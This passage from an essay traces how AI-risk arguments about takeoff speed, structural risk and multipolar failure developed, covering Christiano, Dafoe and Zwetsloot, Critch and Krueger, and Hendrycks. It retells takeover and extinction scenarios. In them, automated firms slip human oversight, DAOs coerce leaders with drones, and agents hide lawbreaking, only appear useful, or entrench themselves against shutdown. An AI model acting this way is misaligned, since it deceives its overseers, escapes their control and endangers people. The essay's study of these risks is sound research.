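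Christiano expected growth to speed up so much that some future four-year period would bring more change than the last two hundred years. Like Hanson, he pointed to how much growth had sped up over history. One argument he considered assumes that software and hardware get 50% cheaper with each year of human effort. Once AI does the work, the next halving in cost takes six months and the one after that takes three, so progress becomes infinite within the year. He thought reality would be messier, but found the basic conclusion plausible. Even then, he treated fast growth and sudden jumps as separate questions.

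His third prediction contains much of the first half of the 2019 post. Christiano's example was PepsiCo, which he said serves human interests today because people run it and the law requires them to act on other people's behalf. An automated PepsiCo might maximise profit, which is useful to society but worthless in itself. Nobody could supervise it closely if a few billion people had to manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers. Near the end of *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, he said he would be sad if our descendants maximised uninteresting values that people gave them because they were "easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time."

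### A definition of slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, Christiano (2018) quantified his disagreement with other researchers. He defined takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over a full four years before it ever doubles within a single year. AI Impacts presents this definition alongside Bostrom's, which only counts the time taken.

World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19⁴ is about 2, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world therefore spends four years growing about six times as fast as today before its first year of 100% growth. In a fast takeoff, it reaches 100% growth without going through those four years first.

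This is a low bar for "slow." The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the figures are as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
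| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Total output doubles again in the fifth year. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI's output goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. The growth figures might look normal for the first two years.

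Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception.

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which was much like the one Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can. He answered the argument from self-improvement similarly, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it.

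Christiano's announcement of the essay contains little evidence that he had changed his mind. He wrote, "I feel like I don't really understand the fast takeoff view," and asked its supporters to explain where their intuitions came from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually took up the invitation, in an exchange that *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* dates to 14 September 2021. Christiano defended a "soft" takeoff and Yudkowsky a "hard" one, as both had done before. Yudkowsky said that Christiano's essay read like Robin Hanson's side of the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, and that he had already dealt with the chimpanzee question in his paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). He still expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until everyone suddenly died.

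Christiano stood by the 2018 essay. He described AI speeding up AI research in almost the same sequence as in 2014: research becomes twice as fast, then doubles in speed again after perhaps six months, then again after three. A participant in the discussion that followed listed Christiano's odds as 70% for a soft takeoff and 30% for a hard one.

Christiano rejected sudden jumps in August 2014, said later that year that he saw little reason to expect AI to be exceptional, and still held that view in 2018 and 2021. No dated statement shows him changing from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a slow one. If he once expected a sudden jump, he must have dropped that view more than four and a half years before *What failure looks like*, too early for the change to explain why he wrote it. On this record, he is an insider who had long disagreed with the classic picture.

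Christiano did become more worried about the loss of human influence. In 2014 he called it the most speculative of his three predictions and the one that coordination was most likely to prevent. In 2019, after about two years of work on machine learning systems at OpenAI, he described in detail how attempts to prevent it might fail.

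## Allan Dafoe, Remco Zwetsloot and structural risk, 2018 to 2020

Five weeks before Christiano posted *What failure looks like*, the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot described AI risks that can arise without a misaligned system or a malicious user. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Adamczewski finished his essay on the changing arguments that month. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale and an affiliate of the centre. If newcomers from the social sciences brought the gradual scenarios into the field, these two are obvious candidates.

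### Harm without misuse or malfunction

In 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually sorted its risks into misuse, such as faking a politician's voice, and accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, such as steering a car into a wall. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national security website *Lawfare*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means studying how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it.

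One way to apply the idea is to imagine changing a single person. Some risks would fall a great deal if a terrorist had better motives or an engineer were more careful. Others would stay about the same, because anyone else in that position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this second kind of risk to avalanches, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

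Their historical example was the European railway system in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

The main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. Suppose a country keeps its retaliatory missiles on ten submarines, and a rival has a 10% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the rival will sink all ten about once in ten billion attempts, so attacking would be suicidal. Now suppose AI makes much better use of data from satellites and undersea sensors, raising the chance per submarine to 99%. The rival would then destroy the whole fleet about 90% of the time.

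This is dangerous even if neither government wants a war. In a crisis, the country with the submarines has a reason to use its missiles before it loses them. Its rival knows this and has a reason to strike even earlier. The software works correctly, its owners may have bought it for defence, and the war might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that this possibility deserved attention, but did not claim that it would happen.

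They also described influence in the other direction, from incentives to technology. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned emergency braking off because they worried that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but a law requiring every company to keep emergency braking on would have helped too.

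Nobody can pass such a law to bind rival countries. The article quotes Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. Each side can sincerely hold this position and still end up with weapons it considers unsafe.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention superintelligence or takeoff, and they described a mechanism more than a complete scenario. The submarine example ends in nuclear war, in which humanity might or might not lose control of its future. Dafoe had written more about the most extreme outcomes a few months earlier.

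### Races and the erosion of values

Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), which he first drafted in July 2017, lists four sources of catastrophic risk: totalitarian government that AI makes very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems that don't share human values, and a gradual loss of values through competition. The third, misalignment, is the focus of the classic argument, and Dafoe thought it much more likely if laboratories or countries were racing.

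Dafoe defined a race as a situation in which being ahead of the others brings large gains. Competitors then have reason to give up safety, openness and democratic control for speed. He suspected that great caution before deployment might be close to both necessary and sufficient for safe AI, but in a race, caution can mean falling behind. He found it plausible that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and wanted researchers to check whether this is true.

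The same thing can happen to values other than safety. Dafoe used the term "value erosion" for a world in which everyone faces a steep trade-off between what they ultimately care about and staying competitive. Even if humanity avoids war, tyranny and misaligned machines, it might keep making this trade until little of value remains.

Suppose two laboratories each have 100 staff and an equal chance of winning. If one moves ten people from safety to product development, its chance rises to 60%. The other does the same, the odds return to 50–50, and each now has ten fewer people working on safety. In a later online discussion, Dafoe defined competitive pressure more exactly as the slope of the curve relating a competitor's investment to its chance of winning, with the rival's investment held fixed. The curve is flat in a lottery, and also for a competitor so far ahead or behind that extra effort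 makes no difference. It can be very steep when two rivals are level.

A reader objected that competition often makes products safer, since customers pay extra for safe cars and baby products and companies therefore advertise safety. The reader saw dangerous AI as a problem because it also harms people who never bought it. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but he thought competitors might accept more danger even if they alone would suffer, because otherwise they would lose. He was using "safety" to mean only the part of safety that does not help a company win. His argument is consistent under that definition, but its importance depends on how large that part is, and he gave no estimate.

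Dafoe linked value erosion to Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution, Hanson's economy of emulated minds and Christiano's writing about greedy patterns of behaviour, so it was not a new idea he had brought from political science. The acknowledgements in the 2018 agenda include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Grace and Shulman.

### Superintelligence, ecologies and electricity

In September 2020, Dafoe published an essay on what AI governance research could achieve. He wrote mainly for people concerned about humanity's long-term future and described three ways of thinking about advanced AI.

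The superintelligence perspective, which many of these readers already held, concerns one or a few agents that far surpass everyone else. In this view, the main tasks are to make such an agent safe, keep its developers from racing and decide who should control it.

The ecology perspective replaces that agent with a variety of AI systems, such as Hanson's emulated workers and Drexler's specialised services. Some of these systems resemble services or companies more than minds. Humans can lose their economic position in such a world without a machine taking over in a single event.

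The third perspective is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary systems could make surveillance cheap, reduce workers' share of income, concentrate markets or weaken nuclear deterrence. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts saw AI roughly this way.

He believed the second and especially the third perspective helped people notice structural risks. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving armoured warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to name one person who could have prevented them by behaving better.

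Adamczewski had judged that risks of this sort were rarely existential. Dafoe answered partly by pointing to existential risk factors, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for things that raise existential risk indirectly. Reducing smoking can save more lives than improving chemotherapy, even though smoking comes much earlier in the chain of causes. Similarly, a democracy that can no longer agree on basic facts may handle dangerous AI badly. Dafoe also saw more direct routes to permanent harm, including a worldwide totalitarian state and competition that locks in bad values. But he did not work through any of these possibilities in as much detail as Christiano had described failing institutions.

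### Is the idea too broad?

A field that includes nuclear strategy, monopoly, social media and superintelligence gives researchers little help in deciding what to do first. One reader of the 2020 essay thought that AI governance, as Dafoe described it, was the whole problem of AI risk, and doubted that secret superintelligence projects and rising inequality belonged together. Another replied that the field was too young for anyone to know where to specialise. Dafoe acknowledged that nobody should fund every problem in social science, but favoured a broad mixture of work. Dafoe (2022) again argued for an "expansive ambitious scope" in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook.

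Structural risk is also hard to delimit, because almost any accident or misuse has incentives somewhere behind it. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Jess Whittlestone and a co-author responded that structure is primarily a perspective rather than a category, so it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural. A better question is how much changing the incentives behind a particular danger would reduce it, compared with other measures.

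They applied this to Christiano's stories, in which competent, well-meaning people hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. The stories involve misalignment, but competition explains why people keep deploying the systems. Whittlestone and her co-author called them slow-takeoff stories, and in a footnote they equated the avalanche idea with a concept Andrew Critch had introduced.

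Their answer clears up a confusion about categories, but someone with a limited budget must still guess whether an arms agreement or another year of technical research would reduce the danger more. The post's main author later commented that the abstraction was mostly unnecessary and confusing, and that it was enough to remember that harm can come from malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of these.

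Other critics worried that calling risks structural excuses people. In the discussion of David Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That fits the railway timetables better than the Uber case, where identifiable people switched off a brake. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that the law already has terms between intent and pure accident, such as recklessness and negligence.

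### Two careers in political science

Dafoe had thought about AI long before he worked on it. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that as an undergraduate he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book that had alarmed Bill Joy. He found its graph of growing computer power compelling but its social predictions much too optimistic.

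Dafoe began graduate work in science and technology studies at Cornell and wrote a master's thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change whatever people want. One of his cases was Japan, whose rulers tried to preserve their social order until American warships arrived in the 1850s. He concluded that military and economic competition limits a society's freedom to live as it chooses. The thesis already contained the core of the structural argument, though it wasn't about AI. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he again argued that a group that gains an advantage from a technology eventually forces the rest to adopt it or lose out.

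He then moved to political science and spent his early career on the causes of war and peace between great powers. According to *Allan Dafoe*, his Oxford Martin School staff profile, he worked on that subject at Yale before 2016. At social events he often talked about AI, then reassured people that there was still time because computers couldn't beat good players at Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the best players. Dafoe had meant to start working on AI after he got tenure, but he decided not to wait and contacted Bostrom.

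Dafoe's first known public work on catastrophic AI risk appeared that November. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) had the classic danger in mind, and warned that it might be impossible to undo the deployment of an optimiser more intelligent than the people who chose its objectives. Stuart Russell was a leading computer scientist, and Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science. The *Lawfare* article followed two years and three months later, and the essay on governance three years and ten months later, so Dafoe was a newcomer on both occasions, whether the line is drawn at five years or four.

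Zwetsloot came from the same discipline. His profile at CSET, the Georgetown University centre where he later worked, lists master's degrees in political science and international relations. A third-party career profile on The Org says he was a research assistant at Yale and Oxford from 2015 to 2018 and a policy analyst at OpenAI in 2018. He compiled a reading list on AI and international security in 2018, which may be his earliest public work on the subject. Even if all his research posts concerned AI, which is unlikely, he would have had little more than four years in the field by February 2019.

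### What Dafoe said about takeoff

Neither the *Lawfare* article nor Zwetsloot's published biographies contain a view on takeoff. Without an earlier statement, he can't be counted as someone who changed his mind.

In the interview, which he apparently gave in 2017, Dafoe offered several reasons why AI might advance much faster than people expected.

- Many abilities might depend on one missing component, such as a good general model of the world, and fall into place once somebody finds it.
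- AI that can do AI research might improve itself repeatedly.
- The necessary computers, data or algorithmic ideas might already be available, waiting for a system able to use them.
- Training a system takes vastly more computing power than running it, so the hardware that trained the first generally intelligent system might immediately run ten million copies.

He also gave the Atari game *Frostbite* as a small example of a jump. In mid-2015 programs were far below human level, and extrapolating from their scores suggested they would not catch up until 2050 or later, but they passed human players by the end of 2015.

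Dafoe clearly hadn't dismissed a fast takeoff, though none of this is a forecast of one. In the same conversation, Wiblin asked him what he would say to people who thought superintelligence was far away or not very risky. Dafoe answered without first settling when it would arrive. He argued that the technology of 2017 was already enough for extreme political danger, and mentioned mass unemployment, a world economy dominated by a few firms, universal surveillance and the exposure of nuclear submarines. He also noted that some authoritarian governments had fallen because soldiers refused to fire on citizens, a protection that people might lose if the soldiers were robots.

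Dafoe made rapid progress the first research question in his 2018 agenda because, he wrote, much of his proposed work on the order and character of important abilities would be wasted if nearly all of them arrived "at the same explosive moment." He listed arguments for and against rapid progress and did not choose between them. He introduced the governance problem with a scenario that is fast by most standards, in which a leading laboratory realises that it could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and science within 6 to 24 months. The "slow scenarios" he mentioned elsewhere in the agenda were those in which other forms of transformative AI were still many decades away.

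In 2020, Dafoe wrote that the superintelligence perspective is most useful if takeoff is fast. He argued that the more a person expects rapid self-improvement to begin soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few leading laboratories. To that extent the common explanation is right, because expectations about speed should affect how much effort goes into structural problems. But Dafoe was uncertain, as he had been in the 2017 interview, so he supported work on all three perspectives. He fits the pattern of a newcomer whose arguments mostly work at either speed, though he learned many of them from insiders.

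### From incentives to cooperative AI

If competition causes the danger, one response is to make cooperation easier. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked whether AI could mediate disputes, monitor compliance with agreements without exposing secrets, or let rivals make promises they could not break. In December 2020, he and seven co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, turned such questions into a technical research programme in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI." They wanted to build systems that understand other agents, communicate with them, make credible commitments and support good institutions. They also warned that these skills have bad uses. For example, making it easier for companies to commit to one another could help them fix prices.

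Dafoe co-founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, which in 2025 published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" by Lewis Hammond and many colleagues. The report divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination (they share a goal but get in each other's way), conflict (their goals differ) and collusion (they cooperate against the interests of others). The actors are mostly AI systems, whereas in the *Lawfare* article they were governments and firms. The report lists selection pressures and commitment problems, which had featured in Dafoe's earlier work, among the causes. Two pricing programs can collude whether takeoff lasts ten years or one, although regulators would have much less time to notice if it lasted one.

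## Critch and Krueger on competing automated companies, 2020 to 2024

On 31 March 2021, Andrew Critch, a mathematician at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, California, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on LessWrong. It contains several stories in which AI kills everyone and no single person, company or machine is the cause. The best known is the production web. Critch also praised the paper "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" in the post. He thought few people worked both on human extinction and on how large numbers of AI systems behave together.

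### From management software to extinction

The story starts when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into "management assistants," programs that read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle some quarrels. Firms that keep human managers react more slowly than their rivals, so nearly every industry adopts the software, and some firms replace their chief executives with it.

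The most automated firms make deals fastest, and they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together these firms form the production web, a network that can keep operating without outside input. One member develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

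Roughly speaking, each firm maximises production in its own industry, but its real objective is a large set of numbers that developers tuned during the early boom and nobody can interpret. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Banks run by humans are too slow to handle the firms' trade, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts can't do much either, because competition cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers have more goods than ever.

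By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the firms no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or ruin things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then tells the story twice more with different details, and all three versions end in extinction. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each firm's spending benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When some citizens ask their governments to shut the production web down, the governments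 find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

### Why it doesn't matter who does what

Critch used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends towards the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people at the front do most of the navigating, but anyone can be at the front, so the process doesn't depend on particular agents. Someone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

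By the same reasoning, aligning or closing one company may do little to stop the production web, because another company can take over its part. Critch described competitive pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a set course as a thermostat does. Faster producers grow and slower ones disappear, which puts companies that rely on humans at a disadvantage because humans are slow.

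The goals of individual firms still matter. Critch thought people could explain the extinction either by what many firms did or by the pressure on all of them, much as scientists can describe a body using chemistry or biology. The first explanation suggests giving every firm's software a strong aversion to marginalising humans, while the second suggests reducing the pressure, for example through agreements that make firms less competitive and more cooperative. Critch wanted both, but said researchers still had to work out how much competition is tolerable. His idea is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk, though he thought they had paid too little attention to the feedback that keeps harmful processes going.

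The argument also assumes fierce competition. One reader, who made everyone they mentored study the post, still found this hard to believe. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers might turn against firms that automate too much.

### The fast stories

The second half of the post is about rapid change. In a "flash war," two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other and its allies if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate after a false report because they have public orders to act on what the machines report. Better detectors would make such accidents rarer, but the underlying danger in both versions is that countries deter threats with threats.

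Version 1d of the production web begins with a company that launches a digital currency and gives away bargaining software. Developers use the software to set up decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that look for profitable deals, negotiate them by email and take a cut. By day 60 there are dozens of DAOs. By day 90 many of them can model human institutions very reliably, and some soon run anonymous news sites that leak true information to make companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

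Most people are delighted. One DAO buys control of property companies and is building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners, whose houses have lost value, receive free cars and yachts so that they won't push for regulation. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers worldwide nuclear disarmament, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them into agreeing.

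Three DAOs then start covering the planet with self-replicating factories. Each factory builds five more a day until it runs out of materials. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The DAOs divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid a war, and humans die for the same reasons as in the slow versions.

Critch asked readers not to be "super focused" on how fast the technology takes off. He thought harmful processes could arise at any speed because they depend on the relations between the participants. He took no position on how quickly the production web could happen. He included fast stories partly because machines make more of the decisions in them, so computer scientists can specify them more precisely. The post therefore covers multipolar outcomes in general, and slow versions of the production web make up only half of it.

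Takeoff speed may still affect the danger, even if the new scenarios don't require a slow takeoff. One commenter argued that the slow scenarios require people to be foolish for years, since they have many chances to notice the problem and shut the systems down. The fast scenarios require much less foolishness because the systems turn on people suddenly. On this view, a slower takeoff would make competing AI systems less dangerous, but it would reduce the danger from a single system far more. Someone who came to expect a slow takeoff should therefore worry less overall, but devote a larger share of the remaining worry to multipolar failures.

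### Would obedient companies behave like this?

Christiano asked in the comments why the owners of these companies lose everything. He argued that a firm whose AI does what the shareholders want can still automate completely, trade at full speed, produce as much as any rival, and then use the proceeds as the shareholders wish. Competition pushes firms to produce, but it doesn't determine what they do with the profits. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned AI systems would work hard to secure them for their owners.

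Looking after people costs money, so firms that spend nothing on them might eventually outgrow the others. Christiano thought this would happen much too slowly to matter. He estimated that if most owners reinvested 99% of their income and one reinvested only 95%, that owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.

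Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are giving up theirs. The AI warns the board that its decisions will drift without the meetings, but the board tells it to stop holding them anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but the boards fail to agree on this, and competition law may hinder them. Critch warned against treating such systems as perfectly aligned because small errors accumulate. For example, multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives a number close to zero.

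Christiano thought that an AI which keeps its board happy with each decision, while moving further and further from what the board really wants, was a textbook case of misalignment, so part of their disagreement was about what the word "misalignment" means. But Critch also suggested that the production-maximising parts of rival countries might cooperate with each other better than the countries themselves do, and Christiano couldn't see how. He argued that an American widget maker that gives its methods to Chinese competitors will do worse than one that sells them, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and planned to address the remaining confusions in a new post.

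Shulman doubted that governments would let things go so far. The leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger in time, and there are few enough of them to bargain with each other. Another participant proposed a flash war in which each side's AI recommends hair-trigger threats in good faith because it misjudges the risk. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that forecast so badly.

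Rohin Shah observed, and Critch agreed, that the story depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if either failure were much less severe. The production web suggests why companies might keep using machines that obey them a little less each year, but it doesn't show that competition alone can kill people whose machines obey them.

### The 2020 report and later work

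Critch had developed most of these ideas a year earlier with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) surveyed 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction. They started from "prepotent" AI, a broader concept than superintelligence. It means technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that humans could not stop even if they all agreed to.

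Critch and Krueger argued that an AI might become prepotent without having more general intelligence than people. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself too quickly for the immune system. They also argued that most large changes to the planet would be fatal to humans, who need a narrow range of temperatures, clean air and water, and complicated food, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars.

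In their report, Critch and Krueger classify uses of AI by how many humans delegate the work and how many AI systems do it. A company or government can count as one human if it is united enough.

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| One human, one AI (single/single) | A customer and a program that recommends films |
| One human, several AIs (single/multi) | A company and its fleet of delivery robots |
| Several humans, one AI (multi/single) | The United States, China and Russia sharing control of a cybersecurity system |
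| Several humans, several AIs (multi/multi) | Cars from Uber and Waymo, with their passengers, on the same road |

Most technical research on catastrophic AI risk concerned the single/single case, in which one person delegates work to one AI. According to Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis," this case won't last long. Soon after one person can effectively delegate work to a powerful AI, other people will want to share control of it, its makers will want to sell copies, and other laboratories will try to build their own. Hanson had made a similar argument about imitation in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

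Critch and Krueger described an early form of the production web in the report, under economic displacement. In this scenario, idealists set up automated corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Others follow in mining, oil and forestry, until the corporations can sustain and expand an economy without humans. People have nothing to trade and therefore no influence, and since nobody is responsible for the machine economy as a whole, nobody makes sure it is safe. Critch and Krueger presented this as a possibility to prepare for. They described the replacement of workers as gradual but did not forecast how fast AI would improve.

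In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch explained why such cases worried him. He thought extinction would most likely result from externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. His example was air pollution, which is like the waste in Alexander's fish farm story.

He expected companies to solve most single/single alignment problems for commercial reasons, because customers won't buy an AI that doesn't do what they want. But no company earns much by making sure that the products of rival firms and countries don't combine to cause a disaster. Progress on single/single alignment could even leave less time for this harder problem, since companies can sell an AI widely once it reliably serves its user.

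Critch compared the likely failure to an unexpected medical bill. The patient, the doctor's office and the insurer could each have checked that the insurance covered the visit, but each had some reason to think someone else would. Nobody wanted the result, and it is hard to say who was at fault.

*TASRA* (2023), by Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies large-scale harms from AI and puts this problem first. It sorts the harms with a decision tree whose first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm is type 1, "diffusion of responsibility." Type 6, by contrast, covers states that use AI as a weapon in war or law enforcement.

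The tree covers every case. An earlier classification by Roman Yampolskiy left some out because he had assumed that an AI's creators share one intention. Critch and Russell admitted that a classification can cover every case and still be of little use, as it would if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They thought theirs was useful because it drew attention to unexpected interactions among many AI systems, as well as to deliberate misuse.

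On 12 October 2024, Critch published "My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech." Health care needs living humans as customers, so working in it fits one aim of the 2020 report, which was to keep people economically relevant.

### Careers and views on takeoff

According to his LessWrong profile, Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, where he applied algebraic geometry to machine learning. As a student he helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to the AI risk community. He has also worked as an algorithmic stock trader and a research fellow at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and later became chief executive of Encultured AI.

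The profile gives no dates for his time at the institute, so it is unclear whether he had done five years of public work by March 2021. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he mentioned teaching a course on the safety of advanced AI at Berkeley in 2018. He spoke as a member of the field when he recalled how hard it had been to discuss extinction in 2014. He was probably an insider by 2021, and he certainly did not come to the subject from outside.

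Critch, who writes about gradual economic change, is a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, but we can't infer from his work there that he once expected a fast takeoff. He didn't describe changing his mind about it in the interview. He did reject the plan of building one superintelligence and asking it to organise society. He thought the plan was logically valid but objected to it on political grounds, because it would set powerful institutions against each other and anyone who announced it would alienate possible allies. One listener guessed from this that Critch considered a very fast takeoff implausible, which may be true, but Critch didn't say so.

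In the discussion of his 2021 post, Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a scenario in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their AI until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance to a single power taking over the world. He said both figures had fallen significantly in about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harm and governments were putting pressure on the technology industry. Neither reason concerns takeoff, and he did not say that one figure had fallen more than the other.

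In 2021 Critch was concerned that researchers in the humanities and social sciences were discovering and promoting most of the risks from agent-agnostic processes, while technical researchers who worried about extinction gave those risks too little attention. Dafoe and Zwetsloot fit his description of the researchers finding these risks. But Critch's list of forerunners also included work by two long-standing insiders, Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* and an essay by Katja Grace. When a commenter objected that people inside the field had made important contributions too, Critch agreed and said he wanted more communication between them and outside researchers.

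Krueger had worked publicly on the subject since at least 2018, when he co-wrote a research agenda on alignment led by Jan Leike. If that was his first contribution, he was still new to the field when his report with Critch appeared in June 2020. The report contains no forecast of takeoff speed from him, so it is not evidence that he had changed his mind. By 2025, when he co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment," he had worked on catastrophic AI risk for more than five years.

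## Hendrycks, Kasirzadeh, and Drago and Laine, 2023 to 2025

Three more accounts of gradual catastrophe appeared between March 2023 and April 2025. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, based his argument on evolution. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, studied how failures spread from one part of society to another. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared AI to oil wealth.

### Natural selection among AI agents

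Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Bostrom had worried in 2004 that competition would favour minds nobody wanted. Hendrycks's 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied similar reasoning to AI products that companies and armies might soon use.

Evolution doesn't require genes. According to conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, natural selection operates on any population with three properties:

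- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers meet these conditions. Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, users left it for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built a browser on the same foundation as Chrome. Hendrycks expected AI agents to meet the conditions too. He expected many kinds of agent, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate their rivals, which is enough for retention. He also expected people to buy and copy some agents more than others.

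Small advantages add up. If one agent in ten follows weaker rules than the rest, and such agents multiply 5% faster in each generation, they make up half the population after 45 generations and about 94% after 100. With a new version every week, 100 generations take less than two years.

The three conditions don't determine which traits win, but Hendrycks thought competition would favour the wrong ones. In his story, a company tells its AI agent "don't break the law", while a less scrupulous rival tells its own agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law on the rare occasions when that would benefit the company. After the agents go months without a mistake, managers stop checking their work, and later give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business, as in Critch's production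 web.

Other bad traits can spread for ordinary reasons too. An agent that only seems useful sells as well as a useful one if buyers can't tell them apart. An agent built into a firm's daily operations will probably outlast one that is easy to switch off. Humans compete poorly in this environment. Computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so Hendrycks estimates that an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think about each second of a conversation.

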